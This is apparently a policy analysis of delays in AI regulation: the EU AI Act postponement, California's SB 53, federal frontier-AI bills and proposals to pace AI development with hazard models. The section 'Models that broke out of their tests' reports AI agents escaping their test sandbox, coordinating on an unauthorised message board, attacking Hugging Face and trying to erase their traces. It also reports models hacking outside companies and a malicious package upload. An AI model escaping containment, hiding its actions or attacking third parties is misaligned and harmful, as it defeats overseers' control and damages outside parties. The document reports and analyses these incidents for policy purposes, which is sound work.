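Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were pleased with the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive but still criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real", because the Union has delayed the law without fixing it. People who want strict rules could make a similar complaint, since a postponement does not by itself produce standards or inspectors.

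The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have tied the start of the duties to a formal decision that the tools for compliance were available, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. Without such a decision, the duties would have started in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states dropped this link and kept the dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but they also rule out an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner. With one standard published about 14 months before the December 2027 date, the standards could easily be late again. Companies have also now seen legislators postpone the duties once, which left firms that spent money to be ready for August 2026 worse off than competitors that waited.

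Civil society groups and researchers also wrote to the Commission in July 2026, but about enforcing the Act. They asked it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the whole regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Soares quotes Touzet as expecting the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She worried that regulators might ignore biological risks and loss of control simply because no visible warning had occurred, which is an example of the evidence dilemma.

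The European Union maintains that the Omnibus leaves the intended level of protection intact. That may be true once the duties take effect, but people have less protection until then. Data-protection, anti-discrimination and product-safety laws still apply, but the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific challenges of AI, partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision. For example, someone who suspects that an algorithm unfairly refused them a loan may be unable to prove it.

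### Did Europe legislate too early?

The Act's history is some of the best evidence against making rules early. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, when most AI products did one job, and it sorted systems by their intended use. A chatbot that can write a poem, screen job applicants and explain chemistry fits poorly into that scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, six days before the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the draft. European Sources Online dates Parliament's position to June 2023 and the political agreement to December 2023. By then the legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models.

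Legislating early created problems, including for the standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before Parliament had settled its position, so the standards bodies began work while the law's text was still changing. That may have contributed to the missed deadlines.

Waiting would have had a drawback too, because the rules for frontier models would have arrived later. The Act took a little over 39 months to go from first draft to entry into force in August 2024. Had the Commission waited for ChatGPT and published a draft in December 2022, a law that moved at the same pace would have entered into force in March 2026. With the same transition periods, the duties on frontier models would have started in March 2027 and enforcement in March 2028, both roughly 19 months later than under the actual Act. A narrower law written with chatbots in mind might have passed faster, so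 19 months is probably a high estimate.

Amending the Act was much quicker than writing it, with the Omnibus taking about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Besides postponing duties, the Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. It also gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. The Union probably could not have done this in eight months without an existing law to amend. But a law that is easy to amend is also easy to weaken, and the same procedure removed the August 2026 deadline.

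On balance, the history supports having a law in place that can be amended, at least for frontier models. It also gives some support to Winter and Bullock's advice to build expertise and legal powers first and add detailed restrictions later. The frontier duties started on time. They are broad, apply to few companies and come with a central office that can demand information. The high-risk duties, which depend on detailed specifications and 27 national administrations, were postponed. However, one law is weak evidence for a general rule.

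### How much of the delay concerns catastrophe

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only failures in critical infrastructure could lead fairly directly to a million deaths. Even there, AI safety components would have to fail at many utilities at once, the backups would have to fail too, and the outage would have to last long enough to kill that many people. Duties on robustness and human oversight should make such simultaneous failures of AI components less likely, but nobody has estimated by how much.

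The Delphi panel's broader definition of catastrophe, which includes the worldwide collapse of democracy, makes a few more areas relevant. AI for policing, biometric identification or influencing elections could help a government entrench itself. The Act has banned some of the most dangerous uses since February 2025, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The postponement leaves those bans in force.

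Nearly all the other harms are ordinary ones, such as a hiring system rejecting a qualified applicant, a family being refused a loan, or a medical device giving a patient a wrong reading. These could affect many people over 16 months, and some could be fatal. But they mostly happen to one person at a time, and courts and regulators can correct or compensate many of them. The duties would probably have reduced the monthly risk of a catastrophe with a million deaths by almost nothing in most of the eight areas and by a small amount in critical infrastructure.

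Europe's delays on catastrophic risk are mostly outside the Omnibus. The duties for frontier AI went unenforced for a year, and there are now too few people to enforce them. In the worked example from the Delphi figures, a year without any of the experts' "pragmatic" safeguards raised the five-year risk from dangerous capabilities by about two percentage points. Europe's enforcement gap would account for only a fraction of that, because the duties already applied, several of the largest developers had signed the code, and the Act does not bind developers that stay out of the European market. The postponed duties matter even less for existential risk, since there is no obvious path from a credit-scoring system or a water-pressure monitor to a permanent loss of human control.

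## The United States without a federal law on frontier AI

The United States is home to most of the companies that build frontier AI models, but it has no federal counterpart to the European Union's law, whose duties on those models took effect on schedule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that members of Congress had not agreed on a national framework, which left AI to state laws and general statutes. They still had not agreed in early December. California and New York passed their own laws, and federal politicians argued over whether to let those laws stand.

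### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

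A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it mainly requires openness. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law has no audit or shutdown requirement and does not limit the release of dangerous models.

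New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed California's incident reporting by about a year. California has still not enacted the bill's audit requirement or its limit on releases. Newsom may now want some of these rules. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an expert report that Newsom commissioned. Under its proposals, state-licensed auditors would continuously oversee the largest developers, companies would have to prove that they can shut a model down, and the state could order a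 shutdown.

### Whether federal law should override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order does not have the legal power of a statute, and Congressman Ted Lieu's office replied the next day that "only Congress can establish" a framework that overrides state laws.

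Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law on frontier AI in their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

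Supporters of a single national law argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one product. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that experience with earlier digital technologies showed such a patchwork to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. But a federal law that overrides state laws can itself delay governance. If it cancelled state duties on the day it passed and gave companies 18 months to prepare for its own, neither set of duties would apply during those 18 months. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

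Congress has moved towards leaving stricter state laws on frontier AI in place. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers' risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but would have let the government block a model. By November 19, Trahan was proposing to keep any state law stricter than the federal one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in early December would override stronger state laws.

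### The federal proposals of late 2026

The narrowest of the current proposals is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that such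 proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compared. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

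Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards while models were still in development.

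| Measure | When the main duties start | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Signed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal rules due 90 days after enactment | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Draft, not yet introduced |
| Kelly's framework | Hazard levels due within six months | Policy outline, no bill |

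Two other bills differ mainly in strictness. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent auditors and set no binding federal safety standards.

This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. The SAFE AI Act will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of its duties would start in January 2029, three years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

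In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei (2026) wrote in September that without action the chances of worst-case outcomes "will explode", probably in early 2027. The column relies on private conversations and gives no probabilities. If we use the Delphi panel's figures for dangerous capabilities and assume a constant hazard, 18 months without any of the experts' safeguards would raise the five-year risk from 12 percent to about 15 percent. A delay in a federal law alone should add less, unless the hazard is rising.

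Until Congress acts, federal oversight depends on the White House. An executive order in June invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, and in September companies agreed to an accord that the White House called "morally binding". Officials have since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Kornbluh calls the government's testing secret and voluntary, while Hashim and colleagues say current practice amounts to approval before release. A later president could end this oversight without a vote in Congress. Kornbluh puts the government testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the Food and Drug Administration's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. Placing evaluators inside every large developer would cost far more than the centre's current budget.

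### Models that broke out of their tests

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in was the last in a series of incidents that began in May. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026) draws on two technical reports about it, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. By July, hundreds of AI agents were working together to escape their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, attacked Hugging Face over several days and tried to erase the traces. OpenAI explained that the test prompted models to attempt advanced hacking to measure how good they were at it.

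Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents that the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Testers had told the models that the test was a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

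Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed a similar failure (*The Indian Express*, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

In these incidents, four leading developers failed to contain models during tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were. The incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but the same mistake with a much more capable model could be harder to reverse.

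### Which duties would have helped

A test environment with no physical connection to the internet is the measure most likely to have prevented the Anthropic incidents. Kornbluh suggests that the law could require one for dangerous models, as it does for deadly pathogens, and Kelly's agencies could make it a safeguard for the higher hazard levels. But Anthropic's testers already believed that their models were in a simulation, so a written rule would have changed little unless somebody also checked the connections before each test. OpenAI's agents worked their way out of their test environment, so a software barrier would have had to withstand the skill being tested. Physical separation is safer, though it makes realistic tests slower and more expensive to set up.

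Outside testing before release would have done much less. The break-ins happened during tests, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. Requiring more hacking tests in badly sealed environments could cause more break-ins. Examiners who inspect the test setup itself are more promising because they could have found a misconfigured connection, but they would need continuous access. METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident at the company's discretion, on its schedule and within limits it set.

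If OpenAI had reported the May incidents within 15 days, regulators and rival developers could have known about them by mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Companies could then have checked their own test environments. Reporting would not have prevented the break-ins that had already happened, only revealed them sooner.

Which incidents developers must report depends on how the reporting laws are worded. SB 53 was in force throughout, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that tried to erase their traces at OpenAI might meet this second definition. Anthropic's four incidents probably meet neither,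 because they involved no concealment or injury.

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own in ways no user requested if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The veto of SB 1047 may therefore have deprived regulators of an early warning. Carson would go further and require reports on incidents in internal training and testing. He would also require companies to keep the logs, which would help investigators reconstruct what the agents did.

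A shutdown capability would have helped only once somebody noticed the problem. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own test at any time, yet the attack went on for days. Liability works less directly, by giving developers a stronger reason to check their test environments if they have to pay for harm their models do to Hugging Face or anyone else. The effect depends on how large and how certain the payments are.

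### The arguments for waiting

The law professor John McGinnis emphasises the benefits that people lose when regulation slows AI. The strongest version of this argument is about victims nobody can identify, such as patients who die because a treatment came late. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could soon prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a rule that delayed this by one month would result in about 50,000 more deaths.

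This objection is to delaying development, so it applies to a law only as far as the law slows useful products. A duty to report break-ins would hardly slow them, but requiring a licence for every release might. Even then, the benefit of earlier safeguards could be larger or smaller than the loss from delay. In the earlier example with a five-year risk of 0.3 percent, having safeguards a year sooner saved more than 200,000 lives in expectation, as many as four months of the lost benefits. Both figures rest on guesses, and the 1 percent is purely illustrative.

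David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, fears that big companies will use regulation to protect themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan in November that Sacks called "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large developers can afford compliance departments that a start-up cannot, and they know more about the technology than the officials who would write the rules. Hashim (2026) provides some evidence for the worry in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, which describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to members of Congress. He found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

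However, that example suggests that companies may seek weak rules as well as burdensome ones, and delaying a law leaves them to set their own. Exemptions for small firms reduce the burden on newcomers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced varied its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The risk of capture is a better reason not to let companies draft the standards or choose their auditors than it is to go without a law. Capture would remain a danger under the SAFE AI Act and Kelly's framework too, since examiners who work inside a company for years may come to share its views.

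An American law does not bind Chinese developers. If it slowed the more careful companies and let less careful ones take the lead, it could increase the risk for everyone. How serious this problem is depends on how long the law delays American developers. Suppose they are six months ahead and must wait one month for tests before every release. They would stay five months ahead, because a fixed wait before release doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. Amodei has proposed a wait before each model is used to help build the next, and that delay could accumulate.

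Reporting and sealed tests take less time than either. Security requirements may even protect the American lead, since Kornbluh reports that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. VandeHei also favors starting talks with China while the United States is ahead. The argument is therefore strongest against long waits that the United States imposes only on itself.

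Some opponents of new legislation say existing law is enough. Courts can award damages for negligence, prosecutors can charge people with computer crimes, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include breaking a published safety promise. The executive branch can also act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

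That episode shows that the government can already block a model. But export controls are a crude way to do it, and they do not require anyone to report what happens in an internal test. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and they need a plaintiff who knows who caused it. After a catastrophe, the company responsible would also be unable to pay the full damages. At $10 million per life, damages for a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, while Kornbluh gives Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. Because a company can lose at most what it is worth, it has too little financial reason to prevent a loss several times larger.

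A more technical argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to do much of what the bills require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an industry blueprint for federal law, finds that the blueprint's evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist. The *Washington Examiner*'s *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly argues that testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Europe had the same problem with its missing standards. This is a good reason not to make release depend on a test score yet, but incident reporting requires no new science. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme largely to give Congress such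 data. A year later, the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The 10^26 threshold

Experience with compute thresholds gives some support to the case for waiting. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

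SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so the total for a new version built on an old model includes the old model's operations. If Kaplan's figures leave out any of these stages, some of the models could still be above the threshold.

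A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. One model above the threshold is enough, so the law covers Anthropic even though most of its models fall below it. But a developer must publish reports only for new frontier models, and must report only incidents that involve frontier models. Neither duty covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the most capable in the world, though it would be well above Europe's threshold of 10^25. Anthropic can still publish a report on such a model voluntarily, as companies did before the law existed.

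Better training methods make a fixed computation threshold less useful every year. If developers needed a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of capability, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take 5 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the law's threshold of 10^26. The law would no longer cover new models at that level, although they would be just as dangerous.

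A threshold in dollars has a similar weakness, because larger models can stay below it as computing prices fall. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training computation costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. The bill provides for such changes by having the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Its revenue test is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a company must have earned $500 million from the system in the previous year, which excludes newly released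 models.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was partly right, since a model's size turned out to be an unreliable guide to its capability. But he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold, and the vetoed bill had a better way to correct it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold from January 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

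## Proposals to slow frontier AI and what they would cost

The bills before Congress would mainly make developers test, report and prepare. Since the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies have gone further and asked for deliberate limits on how fast frontier AI advances, which they call pacing, to give safety work time. Pacing is a form of development delay. It is also relevant to governance delay, because a government that wants to pace AI needs auditors, measurements and legal powers that mostly do not exist yet.

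### The July letter and Amodei's plan

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for one now.

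Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist and three of Anthropic's co-founders signed the letter, and that both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its own training because of the break-in. He also said society may need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

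*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the case for slowing down that same month. The follow-up of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The law would instead require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a check on whether safety keeps up with capability. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that testers could block training as well as releases.

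The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

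The waits would delay superintelligence by less than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests his proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months.

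Two critics want much more delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from a critical level of capability, in which case 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

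### Four ways to slow a company down

*How to pace the US frontier*, published earlier by Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, sets out four ways the United States could pace its own companies, with tentative numbers.

| Option | Example rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Leaves none for safety research |
| Compute minimums | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Buys most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
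| Older research models | Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause at most a 1 percent existential risk a month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The group would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and replace it as auditors became ready for a better measure. It suggests using either the compute minimums or the older research models, but not both.

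Much research makes models both safer and more capable, so an auditor could rarely tell whether a company was doing safety or capabilities research. This matters less because the compute minimums require companies to publish the results. A company that used its safety allocation to build stronger models would pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its competitors.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling, provided that governments can run it competently. The other options slow every company by the same rule, however careful it is. A ceiling lets a company move faster if it can show that its work is safe, which rewards safer but more expensive designs. The ceiling is also the easiest option to abuse, because a government could punish a company it dislikes with a biased risk estimate. A limit of 1 percent a month is also lenient. The group notes that American aviation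 rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether starting today would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

### What a month of delay now costs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, suggests there may be little time left. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

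If AI progress doubled in speed, capabilities would advance as much during one month of governance delay as they previously did in two. Developers would make as much progress during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month preparation period as they used to make in three years.

The difference is larger still if danger grows with capability. Suppose the monthly hazard doubles every year. When the law takes effect after 18 months, the hazard is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times its starting value. If progress is twice as fast, the hazard doubles every six months and is 2^3, or 8, times as high by then.

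METR studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A model that improves twice as fast on well-specified tasks does not necessarily become dangerous twice as fast. AI may also be speeding up safety research. But it has not sped up lawmaking in Congress, so a law written for today's models will probably end up applying to much stronger ones.

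### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down would help depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of running a model of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. State hazard grows with every month the model is in use. Step hazard depends on how much more capable the new model is, and is the same whether the step takes three months or six.

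Suppose today's model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the step to the next model has a hazard of 0.10. If the step takes three months, the total is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. If the company takes six months and learns nothing about safety, the total rises to 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. If it uses the extra time to halve the hazard of the step, the total falls to 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. A slower pace is therefore safer only if people use the extra time to learn how to reduce the risk.

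Gan builds this into a model of a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The monthly hazard is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. S is the company's stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge from research on one model also protects people from later models.

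The model covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company starts with half its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and the rest serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Proposals to pace AI usually promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline, which limits how late each level of capability may arrive so that a rival does not take the lead. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises. In the worked example, the ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay.

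1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because 2^5.8 ≈ 57.
3. If all the computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the company needs about 17 months.
4. Development may take 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the safety work fits.

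It fits within 30 months only if safety research produces at least 0.57 times as much protection per month as Gan assumes. Below that level, no rule could satisfy both promises. The AI Futures Project puts America's current lead over China at four to eight months. If the deadline allowed only four months of delay, the company would have 22 months in total, and research would have to be at least 0.78 times as productive as Gan assumes.

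The 17 months are also a minimum, since the company would do only safety research in that time. Under Gan's workable plan, it does only safety research for the first 12 months and then resumes development at the original speed. The supply of computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

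Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they would lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because the later years, when the models are best, account for most of the total. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety work. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent, and the risk would still be about 8 percent.

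A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance under Gan's plan is only 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end.

### Where the numbers come from

All these inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example" and guessed that a good system of risk ceilings would lower it to 40 percent. Gan makes some assumptions about how such a system would work, then calculates the productivity of safety research from the difference between the two percentages. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so the model's main claim about how much research helps depends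 on the AI Futures Project's guess.

Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk does not change the conclusion about which promises are feasible, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion, but it does reduce the absolute benefit of pacing. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent and every hazard fell in proportion, Gan's plan would reduce it to about 0.3 percent, which is still a large relative reduction but a drop of less than five percentage points instead of 67.

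The model is more useful for showing that the most important unknown is how productive research is. If research is half as productive as assumed, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes up to 25 months late, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity, up to 52 months late. A rival would probably have overtaken it by then.

### When a pause comes too late

A late pause cannot reduce risk that people have already faced. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed passes the ceiling just after month 13. A law that first allowed a pause in month 14 could protect people from later models, but the hazard would already have exceeded the ceiling. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so a law that came only a few months later would miss most of it.

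Beyond a certain point, pausing increases the risk. Another month of waiting helps only if that month's research removes more later hazard than the current model adds in the meantime. At the start, a month of research removes about 0.12 of the 1.386 in total hazard ahead, and waiting adds only about 0.002. By month 16, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, unless the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, which delays the reversal by less than a month. Just before the end, the state hazard (the hazard from running the current model) is about 0.6 a month. A company that stopped there would also need to shut the model down, because it would otherwise keep running a very dangerous model with little further development left for its research to make safer.

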